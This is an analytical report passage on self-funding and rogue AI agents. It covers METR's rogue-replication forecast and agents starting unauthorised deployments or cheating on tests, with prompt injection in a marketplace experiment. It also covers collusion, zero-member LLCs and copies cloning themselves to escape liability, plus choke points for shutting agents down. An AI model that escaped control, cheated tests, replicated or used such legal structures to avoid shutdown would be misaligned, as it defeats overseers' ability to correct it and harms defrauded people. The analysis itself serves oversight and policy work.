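Rogue agents would also have to compete with defenders. AI companies keep releasing stronger models, which banks and hosting companies can use to find intruders. A rogue population with far less computing power probably could not train its own models as quickly. It could download new open-weight models as they came out, which would keep it some way behind the best defenders but perhaps ahead of the careless ones. It would be worse off if developers stopped releasing strong open-weight models. If governments paused the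 development of all new models, rogue agents might use the time to catch up. Governments that could enforce such a pause would also be better able to restrict the agents' access to processors, although agents have no employees or offices for inspectors to find.

### METR's forecast and what has changed since

In its late-2025 evaluation, METR judged that models developed over the following six months were unlikely to manage rogue replication if progress followed its usual trend. It based this judgement on models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half of the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours.

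METR then made a deliberately high projection of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, which it still considered too little for rogue replication. It also argued that software tests make agents look more capable than they are. Agents that solved hard programming tasks had made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a party. An agent trying to replicate would also face fraud investigators and police trying to stop it.

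OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved METR's account before publication, and METR relied on several company assurances it had not verified. The forecast also covered only six months. Air and colleagues cite METR's finding that time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, a model starting from 2 hours and 42 minutes would pass 20 hours about a year later, in late 2026. Passing 20 hours wouldn't show that models could replicate, since METR thought they would need more than that, but METR's 2025 argument no longer rules it out. Its point about messy real conditions has held up better. All 15 of the businesses that newer models started in Andon Labs' trial in November 2026 lost money, even though nobody was trying to shut them down.

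METR has also given more attention to what agents might do inside the companies that develop them. Its *Progress Report* (2025) lists three areas of work for that autumn: the overall risk of losing control of advanced AI, the abilities that could lead to it, and how well automated monitoring works. *Landmark new METR report*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says METR's 2026 report examines whether agents at these companies could already start "rogue deployments", meaning copies that run on a company's computers without its permission. 80,000 Hours suggests that agents might be motivated to do this by training that rewards them for completing tasks by almost any means. METR found that agents often cheated on its hardest tests.

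Such a copy would pay no rent and so could not go broke, which leaves takedowns as the only loss in the growth condition. It could also use the company's strongest model, which an agent outside the company would have to steal. But one company would own all the machines and could switch off every copy it found.

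## Effects on labour, online markets and computing prices

If an agent profits from some kind of work, other people can copy it, or it can copy itself. The copies then compete for the same jobs until the profit is gone. Economists call this free entry. It happens among human businesses too, but a person may need years to learn a trade, whereas a copy of an agent can start work almost at once.

In the invented podcast example, an agent that wins a $40 job gains $3 on average and would break even at $28. A copy that bids $38 takes work from the original and still makes a profit, so the original has to lower its bid to $36. The bids stop falling near $28, or at $29.40 for an agent that spreads its $35 server rent over 100 jobs a month.

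The profit can disappear even if buyers keep paying $40. As more copies apply for each job, each copy wins less often. Once only one bid in 40 succeeds, winning a job costs $4 instead of $1. Computing costs another $6, which uses up the $10 that the agent takes in on average. The agents have then spent their profit on losing bids, and the buyers have saved nothing.

Either way, the copies have to compete with each other for the price to fall. Copies that share one wallet have no reason to undercut each other, so their developer could hold the price at $40 until somebody else built a similar agent.

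### Who gains

If computing companies can supply more capacity at the same price, buyers gain, paying about $29 for a job that used to cost $40. If processors are scarce, the copies bid up the rent on them instead. Once the computing for one job costs $9 rather than $6, the break-even price returns to $40, and the owners of the processors collect what the agents used to earn.

The scarcity of computing power also affects which agents survive. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), anyone can rent computing power for any purpose, so competition moves it to the best-performing AI, and weaker systems survive only if they need much less of it. An agent with a cheap model would have to earn its money from jobs that don't justify using a better model.

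*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can eventually do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. In that economy, people, including freelancers, earn no more than it would cost to replace them with computing. Wages stay above zero, and on average above their earlier level, but the share of income going to the owners of computing power grows until they receive nearly all of it. People keep some inessential work because the processors are worth more elsewhere. Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, is describing a distant end point. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index still fails at almost four projects in five.

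Qu and colleagues expect the first losses among junior and mid-level remote programmers, whose tasks are easy to divide up and check. They expect less change in the design of large systems, and they expect clients to benefit from getting work back sooner.

Cheap machine work can also reduce the pay of people who keep their jobs, because buyers compare prices. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that AI removes a skill's "scarcity rent" (the extra pay it earns because few people have it) rather than the job itself. The paper proposes a reliable way to prove that a person did the work. This would help a portrait painter more than somebody who cleans up spreadsheets, because few buyers care whether a person did the spreadsheet work.

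### What keeps prices above cost

An established agent has reviews that a new copy with its own account lacks, and unlike a human freelancer, it can do hundreds of jobs at once. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) warns that an agent with a large lead in reputation could take over a market, much as a few companies dominate many kinds of software. It could then charge more than its costs, because buyers would not trust a cheaper agent they didn't know.

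The amount of work available also limits how many agents can enter the market. Employers on Freelancer.com, one of the largest freelance sites, paid just over $130 million in fiscal year 2024. If agents won every job there, that money would pay for a small server and the cheap MiMo-V2.5 model for about 44,000 agents. Spending could grow, because low prices make it worthwhile to pay for tiny tasks that nobody would hire a person to do. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* points out that total spending on labour need not fall.

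### Sellers without owners

An ownerless agent that spends its whole surplus on copies keeps adding them past the point where an owner running agents for profit would stop because the next copy would earn too little to be worth the trouble.

Suppose clients offer 1,200 podcast jobs a month at $40, and each job brings in $3 more than the agent spends on bids and computing. An ownerless agent needs 12 jobs a month to pay its rent, so the market can support up to 100 of them. If agents have owners who each want $60 a month per agent, every agent needs 32 jobs and the market can support only 37 agents. The ownerless population would settle somewhat below 100, because agents that only just pay their bills can't afford to replace the ones that go broke. The ownerless market would still be far more crowded than the owned one, with more agents ready to cut their prices and more close to bankruptcy.

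In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) reach a much more alarming result by modelling an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and new machines. Each new machine inherits its maker's software. An efficient machine makes one replacement for itself and turns the rest of its output into consumer goods. Occasionally, an error produces a machine that makes slightly more than one replacement, and its descendants multiply.

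If buyers could read the software perfectly, they would pay less for the faulty machines, and firms would stop using them. A small fault gives a machine a small advantage in numbers and is hard to notice. Ely and Szentes prove that when buyers see only imperfect signs of how a machine performs, the loss in price shrinks faster than the advantage in numbers as the fault gets smaller, so some faults are always small enough to spread. In their model, the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

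The model assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post on an earlier draft, replies that rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. Unlike these machines, self-funding agents can't build servers, so they have to rent them with money from customers. An agent that neglected its customers to make copies of itself would soon be unable to pay the rent. That rent goes to companies owned by people, who can spend it on whatever they like.

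The risk of selection described in the model applies better to ownerless agents than its forecast of zero consumption does. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that evolution alone does not make AI systems selfish or dangerous, and that much depends on who controls their reproduction. Hosting companies have some of that control while agents rent their machines, but none over agents that break into those machines.

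### When every application is fluent

Employers could once judge from a written application how much a programmer wanted a particular job, because answering the post in detail took effort. People who applied for everything pasted in the same text each time. A language model can now write a detailed answer for both kinds of applicant, so employers can no longer use the detail to tell them apart.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) compared job applications on Freelancer.com before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely applications fitted the job post, and click records to measure how long applicants had spent on them.

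| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average time spent on an application | 88 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Value to employers of a better-tailored application | $26 | $15 |
| Value to employers of a better reputation score | $28 | $46 |
| Average winning bid | $113 | $108 |

Each of the two values is the price cut that would raise an applicant's chances as much as a score one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) higher. The later figures for these values and for time spent cover only jobs posted from late March 2024.

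Before ChatGPT, workers who sent well-tailored applications were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024 this was no longer true. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted a good result, but employers can't see it. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, those that took less time tended to score higher for tailoring.

Employers responded by relying more on reputation, a poor guide to ability, in place of applications, which had been fairly good. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers can see about a worker apart from the application, including reputation, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability. Relying on reputation also hurts newcomers, including every new copy of an agent.

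To estimate the damage, the researchers modelled the market before ChatGPT and removed written applications from it. In the model, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost jobs to cheaper rivals once employers could not recognise them. Wages fell by 5%, and employers gained slightly because the lower pay more than made up for the weaker work. The model doesn't allow for new ways of judging applicants, such as a short paid test, so it may overstate the long-term harm.

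If all 63 applicants were agents that each spent 10 cents on a bid, they would spend $6.30 in total on a job that only one could win. Employers seriously considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12, so they ignored most of the extra ones. Freelancer.com has contributed to the increase by offering its paying members a tool that writes applications with one click.

Charging for bids would deter agents that apply for every job. If 63 applicants had equal chances of winning each job, a $1 fee per bid would mean each spent an average of $63 in fees per job won, so many would stop applying for $40 jobs. The fee would be just as much of a burden for a human beginner with no reviews.

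### Experiments with markets of agents

Buyers can use agents too. An agent could read all 63 applications and question each applicant, which might restore some of the lost information. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, tested how well agents choose between sellers. It simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. A purchase had value only if the business met all of the customer's requirements, such as crispy flautas, outdoor seating and live music.

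GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search tool gave them the three best matches. They did worse with an ordinary search, and worse still with a longer list of results. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed.

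All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever taking the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. A seller therefore gains more from replying faster than from doing better work or charging less. This undermines the entry argument, because a cheaper copy will usually lose if its offer arrives second. A few lines of ordinary code may be enough to fix the bias towards first offers, by holding back offers from the buyer's agent until several have arrived.

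Some businesses in the experiment also cheated by inventing awards and customer reviews, spreading alarming stories about competitors, or trying prompt injection on the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models did not, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the cheating business. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may choose better. The researchers generated the menu prices in advance, so the experiment can't show whether competition would have lowered them.

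*Diagon* (2026) describes a newer test market in which agents hire other agents. The reward for a task is fixed at five times what a standard model would spend on it, adjusted for difficulty, so adding contractors doesn't lower it. A contractor that finds a cheaper worker keeps the difference, but it also pays for its own bidding and checking. Suppose a task costs the standard model 20 cents and pays $1. If the contractor's worker does it for 15 cents and arranging the contract costs $2, the contractor loses money unless it gets at least three such tasks at once. *Diagon* therefore groups similar tasks into batches, and real markets for very small jobs would probably have to do the same.

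Sellers' agents might also collude. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, reviews experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. It also cites evidence from German petrol stations, which began to use pricing algorithms in 2017. One explanation is that the programs experiment too little. A program that once lost money after a price cut may never try another, and forcing it to experiment brings prices down.

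Copies of one agent may find collusion especially easy. If two programs can read each other's code, each can follow the rule "keep the price high if the other program contains this same rule", so neither has to trust the other. A newcomer without the rule could still undercut them both, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the vending-machine contest after proposing a minimum price. Collusion is therefore a greater danger where the need for a reputation or a shortage of processors keeps newcomers out.

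### Proposals for an agent economy

Hadfield and Koh see benefits in agents that shop and compare prices for people, because easier searching makes sellers compete harder. They also list reasons for caution. An agent's idea of what its user wants is never quite right. They discuss a model of matching people with partners in which small errors of this kind make a search through unlimited AI "clones" worse than meeting two people in person. Copies of one agent also make the same mistakes at the same time, so the errors don't cancel out. Companies staffed by agents might also grow very large, because agents don't have the communication and supervision problems that limit human firms.

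*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes keeping agents' trade partly separate from the human economy. Agents could use their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. The researchers use "permeability" to mean how easily trouble can pass between the two economies, and they think a highly permeable agent economy is now forming by accident. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped to reduce the total value of shares by about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

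Such a market could settle conflicts between users. If two people want the same hotel room, one person's assistant can give up the room in exchange for agent currency, then spend it later on something its user cares about more. To stop rich users from always winning, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving everyone an equal amount to bid with. The result would be fair in one sense if nobody preferred another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. They concede that a more capable agent would still bid more skilfully, and that people without agents would need some other protection.

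A self-funding agent fits badly into this plan. If it has no user, nobody would receive an allowance on its behalf. It also has to pay for servers, so it would need to convert its earnings into money that hosts accept. The exchange controls would be an obvious place to stop it.

In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) instead proposes a system in which agents are the economic equals of people and need no human sponsor. Owners of processors would list them on a blockchain, and agents would bid for their use with money they had earned. A program would hold a client's payment until the agent proved it had finished the job. Agents without savings could offer their reputation as security for a loan, and would lose that reputation if they didn't repay.

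Much freelance work would still need a human judge, because a program can check that a calculation is correct but not whether a podcast's new intro sounds right. Reputation is weak security for a loan when an agent can drop its old identity and create a new one for free. The lender is then protected only by what the agent would lose by starting again.

### What pay and rents show so far

The average winning bid in Galdin and Silbert's data fell by less than 5%, and the median stayed at $100. Self-funding agents are very unlikely to have caused this fall, because the data end in July 2024 and more than a year later the best agent on the Remote Labor Index could complete only 2.5% of projects. People who used AI to write job applications or to code faster are a much more plausible cause. Across all types of work, a completed job on Freelancer.com paid an average of $334 in fiscal year 2024.

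Later falls in pay would also be hard to trace to self-funding agents. A client sees the same bid and the same work whether a company runs the agent or the agent pays for its own computing, and a person who uses AI for the whole job may look no different. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to link the jobs to the accounts that received the money and find out who paid for the computing.

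The rent for an H100 processor rose by 22% in the month to early September 2026. Hodge's estimate for all the agents identifiable on x402 was at most $11,000 a month, which is not enough to rent one machine with eight H100s. The estimate leaves out agents that pay in other ways, but there would have to be a great many of them to affect the price.

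## Who is legally responsible

A client cheated by an agent has to sue a person or a company, because courts treat a program as property or as somebody's tool. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that existing American law allows a program to have its own company. The essay starts from programs such as Maxwell's StorJ, which could earn and spend bitcoin without a bank account but could not legally own anything.

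### A company with no members

A limited liability company (LLC) is a common type of American company. Its owners, called members, normally don't have to pay its debts. It runs under an operating agreement, a private contract that they can write largely as they like. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
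2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and software rights that the program needs.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The fourth step relies on a model law, adopted by several states, under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The law lists the rules that an operating agreement can't change, and the 90-day rule isn't on the list. The founder could therefore write an agreement that lets the LLC continue indefinitely without members.

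The LLC could own a house, sign contracts, open a bank account, hire a lawyer and sue people. The LLC would be the legal owner and the program would only make its decisions, but no human member could overrule them. The program would have to detect lawsuits against the LLC, because a court can rule against a company that doesn't respond. Bayern suggests that the founder could hire a lawyer in advance to deal with this. The method needs to work in only one state, because other states normally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that registered it.

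### Would a court allow it?

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argued that courts would not let the LLC survive the founder's departure. New York law, for instance, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that this definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same law specifies when an LLC can exist without members. Virginia lets people create an LLC with no members and sets no default time limit for adding one.

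Legislators wrote such rules partly for "shelf" companies, which lawyers register in advance and sell or use later. The rules show that a company can legally exist without members, but they hardly show that anyone intended software to run one indefinitely. Bayern has good answers to Scherer's arguments about the wording, but Scherer's broader objection, that a court would find the result absurd, is harder to dismiss because no court has ruled on it.

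Bayern answers with the example of a robot's LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover who controls the LLC and go to court. It's unclear what wrong they have suffered, or who should get the house if the judge dissolves the company. The example is less helpful for an LLC that has cheated its customers, because a judge would have a good reason to dissolve it and use its assets to pay them.

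If a court required an LLC to have members, the founder could register two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and withdraw from both. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers to become members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to always vote no, which would block every change.

Company law in other countries is less flexible. Since 1915, German lawyers have debated the "Kein-Mann-GmbH", a limited company with no members. Bayern, Burri and colleagues report in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that the prevailing view is that such a company can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves.

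### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), UCLA law professor LoPucki doubted Bayern's reading of the LLC laws but agreed that two companies owning each other would probably work. LoPucki thought this made AI considerably more dangerous and expected such companies to do best in crime.

A program that extorts bitcoin can keep the money without a company, but it can't rent an office, open a bank account or sue a customer who doesn't pay. It could invent a human identity, but that is illegal and someone may eventually discover it. A company gives it a lawful identity, and people are used to dealing with companies whose employees change over time.

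Bayern argued that this adds little, because a program can already do most of these things with the help of one willing person. LoPucki replied that the police can threaten that person with prison, and that most people would refuse to do some things. Copying a business that depends on people also means recruiting more of them, whereas a program can copy itself and register another company, which in Delaware took as little as an hour for $1,000.

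Copying also protects such a company against changes in the law. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning companies run by software. If a program had a company in each, one would survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, there would be a 65% chance that at least one survived.

LoPucki thought researchers might already have solved the problem of earning an income, which now looks too optimistic. LoPucki's warning about anonymity has proved more accurate. LoPucki thought a bill requiring American companies to tell the government who owns them was unlikely to pass. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

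### Attempts so far

LoPucki tested part of the argument by registering a Delaware corporation, BA 230 Corporation, whose charter says it is managed by an LLC instead of a board of directors. Delaware accepted the charter, which is some evidence that a corporation doesn't need human directors, but the acceptance doesn't settle whether a court would uphold it. LoPucki could also still control the company.

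In May 2026 the company ClawBank announced that its agent Manfred had formed Aineko LLC in Ohio without direct instructions, JBizNews reports. ClawBank's developer calls Aineko a "zero-human company". According to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), no person signed the founding documents, and the agent obtained a tax number, opened an insured bank account in the LLC's name and set up a crypto wallet.

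But a company lists a "responsible party" on the American tax form, and this normally has to be a person with their own tax number. A company can also have a human member who didn't fill in any of its forms. So Manfred is better evidence that an agent can do the paperwork than that a company can exist without any human involved.

Delaware may create a type of company for AI agents. In July 2026 its Secretary of State and the chief executive of Norm Ai proposed the artificial intelligence company, or AIC (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, Fortune, 2026). An AI agent would run the AIC's daily affairs, and the AIC could own property, take on debts, sue and be sued. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* explains that each AIC would have one member, a person or a company. The member would have to keep the AIC funded but would be protected from its debts, and the AIC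 would have to keep a log of its activities.

Because of this member, an AIC would normally be an operated agent. But the member may be a company, so the law would have to prevent two AICs from being each other's only member. Delaware was still considering the idea in mid-November (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that on 26 October James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked the state's governor for documents.

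### Laws against AI personhood

Some states have instead passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to AI, along with animals, objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a person in 2024. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines the reasons for the Idaho and Utah laws.

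These laws don't clearly stop Bayern's method, because the legal person in a zero-member LLC is the company, and the state already recognises companies as persons. An Idaho court might decide that the arrangement evades the purpose of the law, but a founder could avoid that risk by registering the LLC elsewhere. A more specific bill, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would stop AI from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

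### One fraud, three kinds of agent

Suppose an agent offers a furniture shop 200 product photographs for $2,000 in stablecoins. It sends the shop false references, takes the money and delivers nothing.

The shop first needs to know whether it has a contract, and with whom. Under American law, programs can make a binding contract even if no person reads it. But the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person the contract binds. An AI agent is not an "agent" in the legal sense, because only a person can be an agent or the principal for whom an agent acts, as Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. Courts treat the program as a tool, so promises made through it are those of the person using it.

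#### An operated agent

The shop can sue the operator for breach of contract and fraud. Blaming the agent would do the operator little good. D'Souza (2026), in *Principals*, recounts how Air Canada tried a similar defense after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal found it "remarkable" that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and made Air Canada pay.

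Under a California statute in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, or that nobody could have foreseen it.

Prosecutors have a harder task because fraud requires intent. An operator who told the agent to cheat is guilty, but one who told it only to make money and first heard of the fraud from the police probably isn't. If an operator ignores complaints and lets the agent continue, that could establish intent even without an instruction to cheat.

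The shop can collect from the operator's own money and property, unless the operator has put the agent in an LLC. The financial company Meow sells this arrangement, and its *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* promises that a compromised agent can lose no more than its LLC's balance. This may be true of the money the agent can spend. However, Bayern points out that an LLC protects its members from the company's debts but not from claims over their own wrongdoing. The shop could therefore still sue an operator who had carelessly set up an agent that was likely to cheat. Meow also requires a named owner who passes an identity check, so there is a record of who the owner is.

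#### An ownerless agent

If the agent has no owner, the shop could try to sue the person who released it. Bayern thinks the designer could be liable in negligence for setting an unreasonably dangerous system in motion. The shop would have to find the designer and prove that a careful person would have foreseen the fraud. Its case would also be weaker than that of a pedestrian hit by an ownerless delivery drone, because the shop lost only money and American courts often refuse negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses.

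A prosecutor would have to prove what the designer intended. LoPucki notes that a designer can give a program a general goal, such as making as much money as possible, and leave the method to the program. The evidence may then support only a lesser charge of recklessness, if the law provides one.

The money in the agent's wallet may be all the shop can collect. If the agent has a zero-member LLC, the shop can sue the LLC. If it has no company, Bayern sees no reason a court shouldn't let the shop sue the program itself, as long as officials could enforce the judgment, for instance by seizing the cryptographic keys from its server. Stablecoins are easier to reach because their issuer can freeze them. But an agent that barely covers its costs may have spent the $2,000 on inference before the case begins.

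A developer who receives part of the agent's surplus is a better target for a legal claim, even if they have no control over the agent. The developer may have some of the shop's money, and the payments are evidence of a connection to the agent.

#### A rogue agent

If the agent escaped from an AI company's tests, the shop would sue that company, which can probably afford to pay. The shop would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. After ROME's cryptocurrency mining and the Hugging Face break-in, a company would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to escape. The shop's loss is still only financial, so a court might reject the negligence claim even if the company had been careless.

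Prosecutors would have little basis for charging the company with a fraud it didn't intend. If criminals had taken over the agent, prosecutors would charge them instead. A claim against the developer of an open-weight model would be weaker, because thousands of people may have downloaded and changed the files.

| Kind of agent | Whom the shop can sue | Whom prosecutors can charge | Whose assets the shop can reach |
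|---|---|---|---|
| Operated | The operator | The operator, if the fraud was intended or knowingly allowed | The operator's, or the LLC's if the claim is only against the LLC |
| Ownerless | Whoever released it, or its LLC | Whoever released it, if intent can be proved | The agent's wallet, and those of anyone found liable |
| Rogue | The company that lost control of it | Anyone who took it over to commit fraud | The company's, if the shop can prove a valid claim |

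### Product liability

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation for a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. Qu and colleagues cite a Florida case in which a mother sued the developers of a chatbot after her teenage son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the product-liability claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on whether a chatbot is a product.

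The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. A person can claim for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of private data. But the furniture shop could not use it, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or give businesses a right to claim. The directive also exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect many hobbyists who publish agent programs.

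A second European law would have made it easier for victims to prove that somebody's carelessness with AI had harmed them, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply or use AI and provides for fines, but it gives victims no general right to compensation. The shop would therefore have to rely on national laws about contracts, fraud and negligence.

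### Payment companies and hosts

If nobody else can pay, the shop may try to recover its losses from the companies that handled the money or rented out the server. American exchanges and other businesses that transmit money for customers must register, check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. A business that ignores these duties risks fines or prosecution, but American courts generally don't let victims sue over a breach of these reporting rules. The GENIUS Act of 2025, which takes effect by January 2027, will require stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze tokens when ordered to.

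An x402 facilitator is harder to classify because it submits transfers but can't redirect the money. This lack of control would count in its favour under the Treasury's 2019 guidance on digital currency, which relies heavily on whether a company controls its customers' funds.

A hosting company usually isn't responsible for a customer's fraud if it doesn't know about it. In the EU it can lose this protection if it learns of illegal content or activity and doesn't act quickly. American law gives online services broad protection from civil claims over what their customers publish, but not from federal criminal charges. The shop may therefore gain more by complaining promptly to the host than by suing it, because a complaint makes it riskier for the host to keep the agent running.

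### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, mixes users' coins to hide who paid whom. In August 2022 the US Treasury put it on its sanctions list because North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. This made it illegal for Americans to use the programs.

A group of Tornado Cash users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash. The sanctions law lets the Treasury block property, and the court reasoned that property must be something a person can own. Tornado Cash's developers had permanently given up the power to change its main programs. Nobody could control those programs or stop other people from using them, so the court concluded that they were not property. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the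 sanctions list in March 2025, and the following month a lower court barred it from enforcing the original sanctions.

The Tornado Cash ruling doesn't prevent the Treasury from blocking the coins in an ownerless agent's wallet. The coins are property, and whoever gets the agent's keys can control the wallet. Most agents also run on a server whose owner can switch them off, whereas Tornado Cash's programs run on every computer in the Ethereum network. The sanctions law's requirement that a foreign country or foreign person have an interest in the property could be a bigger obstacle, because the Treasury might be unable to show this for an agent that belongs to nobody.

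The ruling also didn't protect the people who made Tornado Cash. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of its founders, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. A Dutch court convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. He appealed.

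Someone who releases an agent may therefore be prosecuted even after giving up control of it. However, prosecutors said Storm and his partners had kept running the website most people used to reach Tornado Cash, and had profited from it. A developer who released an agent, took no money and never touched it again would be harder to convict.

### Personality with a bond or insurance

Qu and colleagues consider giving self-funding agents a limited legal personality for practical reasons, without implying that they have anything like human rights. A court could then order an agent to stop, fine it or make it pay compensation. The agent would also have to carry insurance or post a bond, so that someone else holds money to pay victims.

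A bond would give an agent with little money more to lose, but one large enough to be useful could be unaffordable. A $10,000 bond would equal more than three years of costs for an agent that takes $245 a month to run. It would still cover less than a tenth of the average loss from a reported business email fraud, which is $135,000.

Insurance could provide more cover for less money. If one agent in 1,000 caused a loss of $135,000 each year, the average cost per agent would be $135 a year, or about $11 a month. Insurers would add their own costs and profit, and at first they would have little data for setting prices. They would also want to inspect an agent before covering it, which might do more to prevent fraud than the threat of a lawsuit. An agent built for crime would not apply for insurance, so requiring it would work only if hosts and payment companies refused to serve uninsured agents.

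The main danger is that people would use the agent's legal personality to avoid liability themselves. Suppose a developer collects $3,000 a month from an agent with a $5,000 bond. If only the agent is liable, the developer can keep the income, while victims with large losses get no more than the bond and whatever is in the agent's wallet. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* also warns that personhood could protect AI companies from claims over harm their systems cause. The European Parliament asked in 2017 for a study of "electronic" personality for advanced robots, but by 2020 it had concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

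Copying makes the problem worse. If an agent divides its money equally among 100 copies, each with its own company, a judgment against one company reaches only a hundredth of the money. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could escape accountability by cloning themselves. A court can sometimes treat linked companies as one, but it would first have to find the links between them.

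Qu and colleagues prefer to attach duties to the agent's assets, so that a court could freeze or seize its money. People who substantially helped deploy the agent or profited from it would remain liable, especially if they left out required safeguards. This would stop the developer in the example from using the agent to avoid liability.

American law already lets the government sue property itself in a civil forfeiture case, so it doesn't need to decide whether the owner is a legal person. In October 2025, prosecutors in New York brought such a case against about 127,271 bitcoin that they linked to a fraud operation in Cambodia. The government already had those coins in its custody. If an AI agent held bitcoin and hid the keys, a forfeiture judgment would have little effect until somebody found the keys.

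*How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) proposes using companies to identify agents. People would own each company, called an "A-corp", and AI systems would run it. The A-corp would own the computing power and other resources the systems need. Every action would then be traceable to a human owner. The AI systems would also have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since those with different goals could waste the company's resources. Over time, each A-corp should behave like a single decision-maker that avoids harm because it would have to pay for any it caused.

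This would suit an operated agent, whose owner is already known. An ownerless agent would have a reason to join only if it couldn't buy servers and inference without an A-corp. It can stay outside the system as long as some sellers accept stablecoins and ask for nothing else.

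## Detecting, limiting and shutting down such agents

A self-funding agent buys what it needs from companies that can stop serving it. A service is a choke point if many agents depend on it and a few firms or authorities can cut it off. The main candidates are model providers, server hosts, stablecoin issuers, and the marketplaces or websites where agents do business.

| Service | Who can act | How fast | Cost to lawful users | What the agent could turn to |
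|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The provider, or a government that gives it orders | Hours | Mistaken bans, sometimes of a whole company | Another provider or an open-weight model |
| Server host | The host, or police with a court order | Within a day in one of TENNET's tests | Identity checks and wrongly closed servers | Another host |
| Stablecoin issuer | The issuer, often after a legal order | Minutes once it decides, but the order can take much longer | Innocent holders can lose the use of their money | Bitcoin, which has no issuer |
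| Marketplace, shop or bank | The owner of the site | At once, if it recognises the agent | Customers can't use the assistant they prefer | Its own website |

An agent needs a model, a server and money, so a long interruption to any of them can end it. But each provider controls only its own service and has to recognise the agent before acting against it.

### Bans by model companies

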